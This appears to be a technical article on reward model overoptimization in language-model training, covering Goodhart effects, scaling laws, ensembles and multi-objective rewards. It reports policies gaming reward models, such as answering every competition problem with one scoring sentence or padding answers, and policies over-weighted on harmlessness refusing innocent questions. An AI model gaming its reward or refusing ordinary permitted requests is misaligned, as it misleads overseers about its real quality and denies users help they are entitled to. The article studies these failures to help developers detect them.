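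With several objectives, even this mild effect can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the factor is 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.25 for safety, and the two objectives are otherwise unrelated. If a later checkpoint scores 0.4 lower on helpfulness and 1.0 higher on safety, the sum of its scores is 0.6 higher. But the expected change in gold reward is −0.32 for helpfulness and +0.25 for safety, so the expected total gold reward is 0.07 lower. A developer who adds up scores from reward models of unequal accuracy gives too much weight to gains on the noisiest model.

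### What makes quality fall

With a single objective, the formula implies that gold reward can't fall as the reward model's score rises. But Gao and colleagues saw it fall in their experiments, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must have failed. Either the errors didn't follow the assumed distribution or they weren't independent of quality.

Rare but very large errors can make quality fall as the reward score rises, even if the errors are independent of quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model scores it perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds 10 points. With best-of-10, the fault hardly matters, and the chosen answer has an average quality of about 1.5. With best-of-100, the average is about 2.3. With best-of-1,000, the average falls to about 1.4, because there is a 63 percent chance that at least one answer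 triggers the fault, and such an answer is then chosen whatever its quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential decline. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, independent of quality and much more prone to extremes than quality is, selecting for ever higher rewards eventually gives answers no better than the starting policy's. If the error's tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps growing.

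They also prove that a penalty on KL divergence does not always protect against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in 10,000 by 100 points. A policy that gives such answers 1 percent of the time gains about 1 point of average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.04. If the reward model instead overrates one answer in 100 million by 10,000 points, a policy can get the same gain by giving such answers one time in 10,000, at a divergence of only 0.0008. Almost all of the policy's answers stay the same, so its quality barely changes.

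El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In the proofs by Kwa and colleagues, quality returns to where it began, which is the weak form. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and quality are independent. It finds that too much optimization can be harmful as well as useless when the error is heavy-tailed and the goal is light-tailed.

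Heavy tails are probably not the main problem for current reward models. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B, a reward model, to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. When they searched for short texts with unusually high scores, they found only texts with modest scores, which the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce. But their proof that quality keeps growing depends on independence, which they say seems to fail in practice.

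Independence could fail if, for example, the reward model learned to favor length. Suppose the answers in its training data run from 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones are usually better. The reward model could fit these data by adding a point for every 100 words. If readers like 400-word answers best, a policy that goes from 200 words to 400 improves on both the proxy and the gold reward. When it goes on to 800 words, it gains another 4 points of proxy reward, but readers like its answers less. The error grows with length, which training is changing, so it isn't just noise. Gao and colleagues think that failures of this kind, outside the range of the training data, mostly explain the falls they observed.

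### Measuring overoptimization with a gold model

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They set aside 10,000 pairs for testing and used up to 90,000 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

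With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two formulas fitted well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

R is the average gold reward, with the starting policy at zero, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant a describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted new results for n up to 60,000 well.

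For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward changes with d at a rate of 1 − 0.4d, so it peaks at d = 2.5, where it equals 2.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 1.25. The KL divergence at that point is 6.25. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, this corresponds to an n of about 1,400. The table also includes an invented proxy reward that rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. In the experiments, the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, although no simple formula fitted it well.

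| n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 2.28 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 3.80 |

The proxy reward rises just as steadily after the peak at n = 1,400 as before it, so a developer who saw only the last column would choose n = 60,000. The answers would then be about as good as with n = 80, but would take 750 times as much compute. The peak is also quite flat, so stopping early loses little. At n = 100, the developer already has 94 percent of the largest possible gain.

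One of the study's test questions was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about potholes and had a higher gold reward than the sponge. The gold reward rises and then falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions.

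Reinforcement learning can do serious damage more easily than best-of-n. Under the best-of-n formula, the whole gain disappears at twice the d of the peak, which in the example would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the d of the peak, but reinforcement learning can get much further from the starting policy because each step builds on the last. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while that of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n.

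Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the policy could be optimized further before the gold reward fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even the larger proxies were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

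Penalizing KL divergence didn't improve the gold reward at any given divergence. The penalty acted like stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings. Because the peak is regular, a developer could locate it once with human ratings and then stop later runs at the same divergence, provided the reward model and the training method stay the same. The divergence at the peak doesn't carry over between methods, since reinforcement learning requires much more divergence for the same gain.

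The main weakness of these experiments is that the gold reward also comes from a reward model. The proxies were trained on its labels and had the same architecture, so they may have imitated it unusually well. If the gold model scores confident answers too highly, a policy that becomes too confident will seem to improve on both measures. Quality as judged by human readers could then peak earlier than the gold reward does.

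Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues of direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. Quality still declined at high KL divergence, sometimes before the first pass through the data was complete. The survey also cites a proof by Khalaf and colleagues that quality inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of methods that select among finished answers, as best-of-n does.

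### How the amount of data limits optimization

A developer would like to know how far a reward model trained on a given number of comparisons can take a policy. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026:

largest gain in gold reward ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit.

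The proof treats the gold rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy gains by moving probability towards the best answers, but these are rare, and making them common requires a large divergence. With a divergence of at most K, the average gain in gold reward can't exceed σ√(2K).

The comparison data impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about any others, so a developer can at best find the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of 2M normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2M). If only a fraction p of the answers suit a given prompt, 2M becomes 2pM.

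Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to these limits. They pick about √(2M) answers and rank them by comparing every pair once, which takes at most M comparisons. The policy chooses the highest-ranked answer from as large a random group as K allows. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so when M and K are large, the policy's gain is below the limit by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy labels change the constants but not the form of the law.

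To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them to make 300,000 comparisons, and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they searched for the amount of optimization against each proxy that gave the highest gold reward, using both best-of-n and the exponential tilt that PACE uses.

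A curve based on √log M explained between 97 and 99 percent of the variation in these peaks, or about 95 to 96 percent when added noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n and clean labels, √log M explained 99.2 percent, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference from √log M. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the advantage of √log M over log M was statistically significant but small.

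The evidence for slowly diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Each curve is also based on only ten trained proxies. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from seeing more kinds of question. Aouad and colleagues tested only how the peak depends on M. They did not train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human labels.

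If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40 percent. The law also suggests letting the KL divergence grow in step with log(pM). Doubling the number of comparisons then adds 0.69 to the divergence a developer can usefully allow, which is about the same as doubling n in best-of-n. More data therefore keeps the score informative for longer, but not much longer in reinforcement learning, where a policy can move far from its starting point in a few hundred steps.

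A developer can't use the law to decide when to stop, because p is unknown. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 if every answer is relevant to every prompt and 8.0 if only one in 100 is. The law also predicts only that the best achievable gain levels off, not that it falls. In the proof, the proxy reward of each answer is the best possible estimate of its gold reward given the data, so on average the proxy never overstates the gain. A trained reward model is a worse estimator, and a policy can exploit its additional mistakes.

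### Runs checked against real tasks

In both sets of experiments, the gold reward came from another reward model. Other researchers have compared the reward during training with performance on tasks that have known answers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, using one of its earlier language models as the judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model R1, plots this reward trending upward during training while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, declines. The paper calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model being trained earns reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. It checked answers in mathematics, programming and logic by rule rather than with learned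 reward models.

This evidence comes from a major developer's own training, but it is limited. The paper doesn't quantify the decline or report how many problems the plot covers. The reward model had also learned only from questions that don't need reasoning. The policy may have become more helpful on ordinary questions while getting worse at programming, which would be a trade-off between two objectives rather than overoptimization. Human ratings of helpfulness from the same run could have shown whether this happened. Either way, a developer who watched only the helpfulness reward would have missed the decline in programming.

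A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which should make it harder to earn reward with a bad argument. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, with only these scores as the reward. In one run, with a process reward model from Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy on the same problems never exceeded 3 to 4 percent. In the other run, with a larger process reward model from Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which scored well because the Qwen model penalizes wrong steps and the sentence contains none.

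Tiwari and colleagues then rephrased the Skywork-trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. About 43 percent of the gain therefore depended on wording alone. The remaining 57 percent didn't necessarily come from better reasoning, since the policy still solved almost none of the problems.

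These two runs are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 3 to 4 percent is about one problem. The policy could solve almost none of them at the start, so it had little accuracy to lose and produced few correct solutions for the training to reinforce. The runs show that a reward can rise almost to its maximum without any progress, but not that a capable policy would lose its skill in the same way. A developer would also have had good reason to doubt the reward, since a model this small shouldn't get perfect scores on competition mathematics.

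Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, measured the accuracy of a legal model with 8 billion parameters on 84 held-out yes-or-no questions at three early checkpoints. Their reward was a deliberately crude formula that counts citations, legal terms and words, rather than a learned reward model.

| Step | Reward | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 | 42 |
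| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 | 37 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 | 28 |

A developer who picked the checkpoint with the highest reward would have chosen the one with the lowest accuracy. But this is a single run, and the difference of 14 answers is only about twice what chance typically produces between two tests of this size. The KL divergence in the training log is also only 0.007 at step 45. If that figure is for whole answers, training could have changed accuracy by at most about 6 points. So either the figure is an average per token, or much of the fall in accuracy is due to chance.

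The result at the end of training, after 476 steps, is much firmer. Accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072, mostly because the policy stopped giving an answer. Sahoo and Shenk had limited responses to 256 tokens and asked for the verdict on the last line, but the reward kept favoring more words than would fit. The share of responses with a proper verdict fell from 90 percent to 11 percent. Those verdicts were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent before training, though there were only about 35 of them. Training made the policy useless under these conditions, but it may not have reduced the policy's legal knowledge.

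How much a model improves as its reward rises also depends on what the reward measures. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer questions about charts. When the reward depended only on the format of the response, it rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Accuracy rose 0.17 units for each unit of reward, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 when the reward took the answer into account.

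### Early gains and runs without a reversal

A reversal isn't inevitable in a run of ordinary length. Llama 2's developers saw no divergence between their reward scores and human preferences. They replaced their reward models repeatedly and kept the reinforcement learning short, so Llama 2-Chat may never have reached the peak. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who trains a new reward model on fresh labels at regular intervals. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, using k reward models in succession moves the peak k times as far from the starting policy if a and b stay the same for each new reward model and the distances d add up. Those assumptions are optimistic, however. Wang and colleagues cite later work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model slowed overoptimization, but each round helped less than the one before.

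Many policies also fail to find the flaws in their reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight publicly available models on a task with an exploitable reward and measured their true success separately. Only two learned to exploit it. The others could still improve, because genuine solutions also earned reward. After the models were fine-tuned on about 15,600 examples, 1.2 percent of which contained the exploit, most learned to use it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two ended up using it more than 96 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B still did not learn to use it. A developer therefore can't infer from one run without exploitation that the same reward will be safe with another policy, or even with the same policy after different fine-tuning.

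*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in an LLM judge, for example towards answers that praise themselves, and trained policies on its scores. In most of the settings it describes, the biased judge's score kept rising after a certain step while the score from an unbiased version fell or levelled off. This didn't happen in two settings, perhaps because the policy produced the favoured behaviour too rarely for training to reinforce it. The step at which exploitation began varied widely, so a developer can't assume that a fixed number of training steps is safe.

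Before that point, the gains are usually real. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without showing it any correct answers. The reward was the probability that the model would reply "Yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent. Over six runs, it stayed close to the accuracy of a model trained with the correct answers. A developer who tracked only the reward during this period would have correctly concluded that the model was improving.

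When Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled up with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Stopping in time would have avoided the collapse, but the only way to tell when to stop was to measure accuracy on problems with known answers.

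A few known answers also prevented most of the damage. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answer for 10 percent of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer run. With 1 percent, it declined only slightly. This supports the view that a small amount of ground truth can help a lot, though here it was part of the training signal and wasn't used to correct a measurement afterwards. The result also comes from one kind of task, in which each answer is a number that is either right or wrong.

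## Do several reward models check one another?

When a single process reward model supplied all the reward, a small policy learned to answer every competition problem with the same opening sentence. A second scorer that checked for a final answer would have given that sentence a lower score. The hope behind using several reward models is that an answer that exploits a flaw in one should fail another, revealing the flaw without a benchmark.

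A second reward model may have the same flaw as the first. Reward models often start from the same base models and learn from overlapping sets of comparisons, and the people or models that labelled those comparisons may have similar preferences. If two reward models overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers will score well on both.

### Thresholds in a composite reward

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied overoptimization with a composite reward, a weighted sum of simpler scores. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One of their two scores, METEOR, compares a reply's words, synonyms and phrasing with those of the real next line. The other is 1 if a classifier assigns the reply the same intent as the real line, such as asking a question,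 and 0 if not.

When Moskovitz and colleagues trained on either the intent or the METEOR reward alone, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the turning point a proxy point, because beyond it the reward no longer tracks quality. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. It peaked at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, which differed from the proxy points for each reward alone. They attribute the difference to the correlation between the rewards.

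An invented example shows how this can happen. Let x and y be the gains on the two scores, and let quality be 4x + 4y − x² − y² − xy. The last term represents a fault that gets worse when both scores rise. If training on the first score leaves the second at zero, quality peaks at 4 when x = 2. If the two scores rise together, quality peaks at 5.33 when both are at 1.33. A developer who found each threshold separately and then pushed both scores to 2 would get a quality of 4, no better than with one score alone. Moskovitz and colleagues tested only one pair of scores, so their results show that thresholds can interact but not how they change as the correlation grows.

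Their remedy was to train each score up to its threshold and no further. During training, a score's weight rises while the score is below its threshold and falls once the score is above it. In one version, the weight can turn negative, which pushes the score back down. That version also kept the policy as close as possible to its starting point, and it had the best evaluation score at the end of training. Thresholds 10 percent higher or lower gave worse results, and so did the thresholds found separately. The method also stayed more stable than fixed weights when training lasted three times as long.

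The evaluation score averaged three measures of overlap with the real line and three of variety and length, with no human judgement. Moskovitz and colleagues deliberately looked for a measure that would fall when either reward went too far, so the reversal was built in. The real results are that the thresholds interact and that the constraints help. Finding the thresholds takes repeated access to the evaluation score, which they count as a weakness. A search during a single, longer run took less computation but still needed that access, so the method depends on ground truth.

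### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models for the same objective. The developer combines their scores, usually by taking the average or the lowest. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove when averaging works. They consider reward models drawn at random from one source, such as repeated training runs. As the number of models, n, grows, the best policy for their average score approaches the best policy for the average of all the models the source could produce. The expected gap in gold reward between the two policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The policy ends up as good as one trained on the gold reward if the models' errors cancel out in that larger average, but it learns to exploit any error the models share.

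The size of the effect depends on the KL penalty. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one model in four overrates an answer by 4 points and the others score it correctly, the average overrates it by 1 point. With λ = 1, that error multiplies the answer's probability by 2.7 before rescaling, compared with 55 for the faulty model alone. If all four models overrate the answer by 4 points, the factor stays at 55. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.25, the factor is also 55 when only one model is wrong.

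Shared errors also limit how much averaging several reward models reduces ordinary noise. If a model's errors vary as much as quality does, half of the apparent gain is real. Averaging four such models with independent errors raises that share to 80 percent. If half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, averaging four raises it to only 62 percent, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67 percent.

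Monteiro Paes and colleagues connect this limit to the "herding" that Eisenstein and colleagues observed in experiments, where ensembles removed independent errors but kept shared ones. Members of an ensemble often come from the same base model, so shared errors are likely. The proof doesn't show how many models a developer needs. The gap depends on a constant whose worst-case value is almost 5 billion when scores lie between −1 and 1 and λ is 0.1. The paper includes no ensemble experiments and relies on earlier ones for evidence that ensembles help in practice.

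### One network with two kinds of score

Training one network with two kinds of output takes less compute than training several reward models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, built such a network, called SMORM. It outputs an overall score learned from comparisons and a set of ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They reasoned that several ratings at once would be harder for a policy to game than one overall score.

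Zhang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n for n up to 405, on prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data. The gold model was a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The gold reward fell under best-of-n with GRM, an earlier method that also trains the reward model to generate text. It fell under reinforcement learning with ODIN, an earlier method that scores quality and length separately. With SMORM it kept rising in both tests. When they built the reward models on Mistral 7B instead of a smaller base model, the gold reward no longer clearly fell with GRM or an ordinary reward model, but SMORM still reached higher gold rewards.

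This is good evidence for training on both kinds of label, but not that the two outputs check each other. SMORM did about as well using only the comparison score as it did averaging both outputs. The benefit came from learning both tasks in a shared network, which improved the comparison score itself. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a high comparison score guarantees a minimum average attribute rating. This is useful in training, but if the second score has to be high whenever the first is, a developer can't use it to detect that the first is wrong.

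Two separately trained models are more independent, but a weak one can make the average worse. Under best-of-n sampling, adding a separate attribute model to an ordinary reward model gave a lower gold reward than using the ordinary model alone. Such attribute models stay weak because good attribute ratings are scarce. In one comparison on RewardBench, where random guessing scores about 50 percent, an attribute model trained alone scored 50.6 percent, while SMORM's attribute ratings scored 63.6 percent.

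Ensembles had mixed results on the same benchmark. When trained on 40,000 comparisons, an ensemble of three reward models scored 65.2 percent on average and a single model scored 64.2. But the ensemble's accuracy on safety was 58.8 percent, compared with 66.2 for the single model. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the ensemble, even though it was worse at recognizing unsafe answers.

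The gold model in these experiments was trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. In a second set of tests, the proxies were trained on a sample of the same collection, so they and the gold model may share its biases.

### Qualities that reward models fail to capture

Reward models can check one another only on qualities that at least one of them can detect. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested which qualities reward models can detect, using a benchmark called MRMBench. They froze each reward model and trained a small classifier to predict six qualities of an answer from the list of numbers that the model uses to compute its final score. In the harder version, the classifier chose between three levels, such as harmful, slightly harmful and harmless. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for four of the reward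 models.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.3 | 71.8 | 51.5 | 68.6 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 79.8 | 72.8 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 59.3 | 65.3 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 70.1 | 68.6 | 43.8 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 66.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 79.3 | 71.7 | 28.2 | 21.4 | 38.2 | 62.5 |

None of these models leads on every quality, and Huo and colleagues report the same for all the reward models they tested. GPM is the best of the four on harmlessness and Eurus on coherence, which is some reason to combine them. But even with GPM, the classifier places only about half of the answers at the right level of correctness. If every model in a group is weak on correctness, the group may still approve answers that are wrong but well written.

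Some of the figures probably reflect the classifier more than the reward model. RM-Mistral-7B's 21.4 percent for coherence is worse than guessing among three levels, yet it scored 72.6 percent on the easier version with two levels. RM-Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, scored 21.5 percent for coherence and the same 38.2 percent for complexity, perhaps because both classifiers gave nearly every answer the same label. The test also shows only whether a reward model contains information about a quality, not whether its final score uses that information.

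### Gains on one objective and losses on another

Training on several objectives can harm one of them even if every score is correct. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* trained small language models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared ten ways of combining them. It counts a run as interference if one objective falls well below its peak while another improves. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell.

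The choice of language model mattered more than how the rewards were combined. Two Qwen2.5 models accounted for 18 of the 19 runs, while most methods improved all three objectives on a Qwen3 model of similar size. Reinforcement learning is unstable even with one objective, so the study also included a Qwen2.5 model trained on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5 percent, compared with 35.9 percent with all three rewards, so most of the damage came from combining the rewards.

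The paper derives a rule for what happens to each objective in one small training step:

change in objective ≈ step size × covariance of the objective's reward with the combined score

An objective improves if it has a positive covariance with the combined score, meaning that answers with high combined scores also tend to do well on that objective. If the combined score is a weighted sum of rewards, this covariance is the weighted sum of the objective's covariances with each reward, including its own variance. Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.16 and covariances of −0.08 with clarity and −0.10 with conciseness. With equal weights, its covariance with the combined score is (0.16 − 0.08 − 0.10)/3, or about −0.007, so accuracy falls. With half of the weight on accuracy and a quarter on each of the others, the covariance is 0.035, so accuracy rises.

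The rule covers only the next step, and its warning sign can fail. In the mathematics runs with equal weights, the covariance for accuracy was negative on fewer than 1 percent of prompts, but accuracy still fell from a peak of about 50 percent to 36 percent. In a run on news summaries, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. The score for faithfulness rose, while the score for covering the article's content fell from 0.241 to 0.054. A summary of a few words can hardly contain anything false, so a faithfulness score does not protect against empty summaries.

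The paper's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance drops below a target. With the highest target tested, accuracy fell 10.1 points from its peak instead of 14.9, but conciseness was somewhat worse. COVER did not prevent the summaries from collapsing.

A developer who tracks each objective's score separately can see when one objective interferes with another, because the losing objective's score falls. The developer can see overoptimization only if it happens to lower one of the other scores.

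### Hypervolume and its reference point

Studies of training on several objectives often define each objective by a reward model and use its scores both to train and to report results. *Which Preferences to Train On?* does this in its main comparison. Its method, MAESTRO, trains one policy whose prompt states the desired weights, for example 80 percent harmless and 20 percent helpful. The policy's scores at eleven settings of the weights trace its Pareto front.

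Such studies usually compare whole fronts by their hypervolume. With two objectives, each point on the front is one corner of a rectangle, and the opposite corner is a fixed reference point that is worse on both objectives. The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting any overlap once. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, train several policies together to maximize the hypervolume, because it is larger when the policies are both good and different from one another.

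The ranking of two fronts can depend on the reference point. Suppose front A has points at (1, 3) and (3, 1), and front B has a single point at (2.2, 2.2). With the reference point at (0, 0), A's two rectangles each have an area of 3 and overlap by 1, so its hypervolume is 5. B's hypervolume is 2.2 × 2.2, or 4.84.

| Reference point | Front A | Front B | Larger front |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5.00 | 4.84 | A |
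| (0.1, 0.1) | 4.41 | 4.41 | Neither |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.25 | 2.89 | B |

Lowering the reference point adds a strip along each axis, with a length equal to the front's best score on that objective. Lowering it therefore shifts the advantage from fronts with balanced models to fronts with extreme ones.

This is a problem for reward models trained on comparisons, because their zero is arbitrary. Subtracting 0.5 from every score while leaving the reference point at (0, 0) has the same effect as moving from the first row of the table to the last, so B overtakes A. A change of units can reverse the order in a weighted sum, but here it multiplies both areas by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged.

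Mukherjee and colleagues rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1, then measure from (0, 0). The developer chooses a constant in the rescaling that determines which performance counts as zero, and so in effect chooses the reference point.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* sets the reference point for each objective at the lowest score of any method in the comparison, minus a tenth of the range of scores. Adding a constant to the scores therefore has no effect, but the choice of methods to compare can change which one wins. If A and B are the only fronts, the reference point is (0.8, 0.8), and B wins by 1.96 to 0.84. Adding a useless third method that scores (0, 0) moves the reference point to (−0.3, −0.3), and A then wins by 6.89 to 6.25.

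MAESTRO had the largest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives. Its lead was substantial on harmlessness and helpfulness, at 10.6 to 9.5 for the next best method. On summarization it led by only 1.478 to 1.470, a gap far smaller than the variation between its own runs. Another method, Panacea, had the smallest hypervolume on summarization but the highest average reward when each answer was scored with the weights in its prompt. Which method looks best can therefore depend on the summary measure as well as on the reward models.

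### Rescoring with held-out reward models and other judges

*Which Preferences to Train On?* also tested whether its results depended on the scorers used in training. It rescored the answers each method had already produced for harmlessness and helpfulness, using one held-out reward model per objective. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) fell well behind the methods that use reinforcement learning.

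RiC fine-tunes a policy on answers labelled with their reward scores, then prompts it for high-scoring answers. The paper concludes that RiC had fitted those particular reward models rather than the objectives behind them. This is plausible, but RiC already had the smallest hypervolume (6.6) of the five methods in the main table for this pair under the original scorers. The paper plots the rescored fronts but doesn't report their hypervolumes, so it is hard to tell how much further RiC fell.

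The rescoring also showed a fault in every method. On the HH-RLHF dataset, policies with most of their weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals positive scores, while the held-out one gave them negative scores. Under the held-out scorers, policies that gave more weight to harmlessness also did worse on both objectives. Because a reward model's zero point can be arbitrary, a different zero point could explain the change of sign, but it could not explain this decline.

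The top methods kept their order under the held-out scores because they had all trained on the same faulty score, but the order of the policies within each front changed. Under the original scores, the policies that refused most were the safest, but under the held-out scores they were worse than more balanced policies on both objectives. Choosing between checkpoints of one run is more like choosing within a front than between methods, so the change within fronts matters more for that purpose.

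The helpfulness score did not prevent the refusals, even though the two training scorers often disagreed, ranking only 26 percent of pairs the same way on a sample of answers from before this training. Refusing presumably lowered the policy's helpfulness score, but that loss matters little when nearly all the weight is on harmlessness. The fault did not appear on the other dataset, BeaverTails, because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is usually right.

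Other studies have used an LLM judge as the second opinion. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons, used each one to train the same policy, and measured how often the trained policy beat the original. For most qualities they used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. These win rates correlated with the reward models' MRMBench accuracy at above 0.8 for every quality, so the judge and MRMBench broadly agreed on which reward models were better. But the ten models differed mainly in how much data they were trained on, and such differences are probably easier to detect than those between neighbouring checkpoints.

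Changing the judge can shrink a model's lead or introduce a new bias. Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT shrank when GPT-4 was the judge, while using GPT-6 Luna as the judge introduced a new bias. Agreement with an LLM judge is more convincing if the judge comes from another developer and was trained on different data.

A developer can also look for answers that the reward model is unlikely to judge well. Huo and colleagues measured how far each answer's internal representation lay from typical examples of the six qualities, and left the most distant answers out of training. In one run, this raised the trained policy's win rate from 57.3 to 62.5 percent, whereas leaving out the same number at random lowered it to 54.3 percent. The method may catch unfamiliar answers, but not familiar ones that the reward model has always overrated.

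Agreement between two reward models is weaker evidence that they are right when their errors are more closely related. If each ranks 80 percent of pairs correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 68 percent of pairs and are right on 94 percent of those. If they agree on 90 percent of pairs, they are right on only 83 percent of those. If they always agree, they are right 80 percent of the time, the same as either one alone. High agreement can therefore come from shared errors as easily as from accuracy, and a developer needs some ground truth to tell which. Disagreement is easier to interpret because one of the two must be wrong. Pairs on which they disagree are good candidates for human labels, although labelling only those would miss every error the two reward models share.

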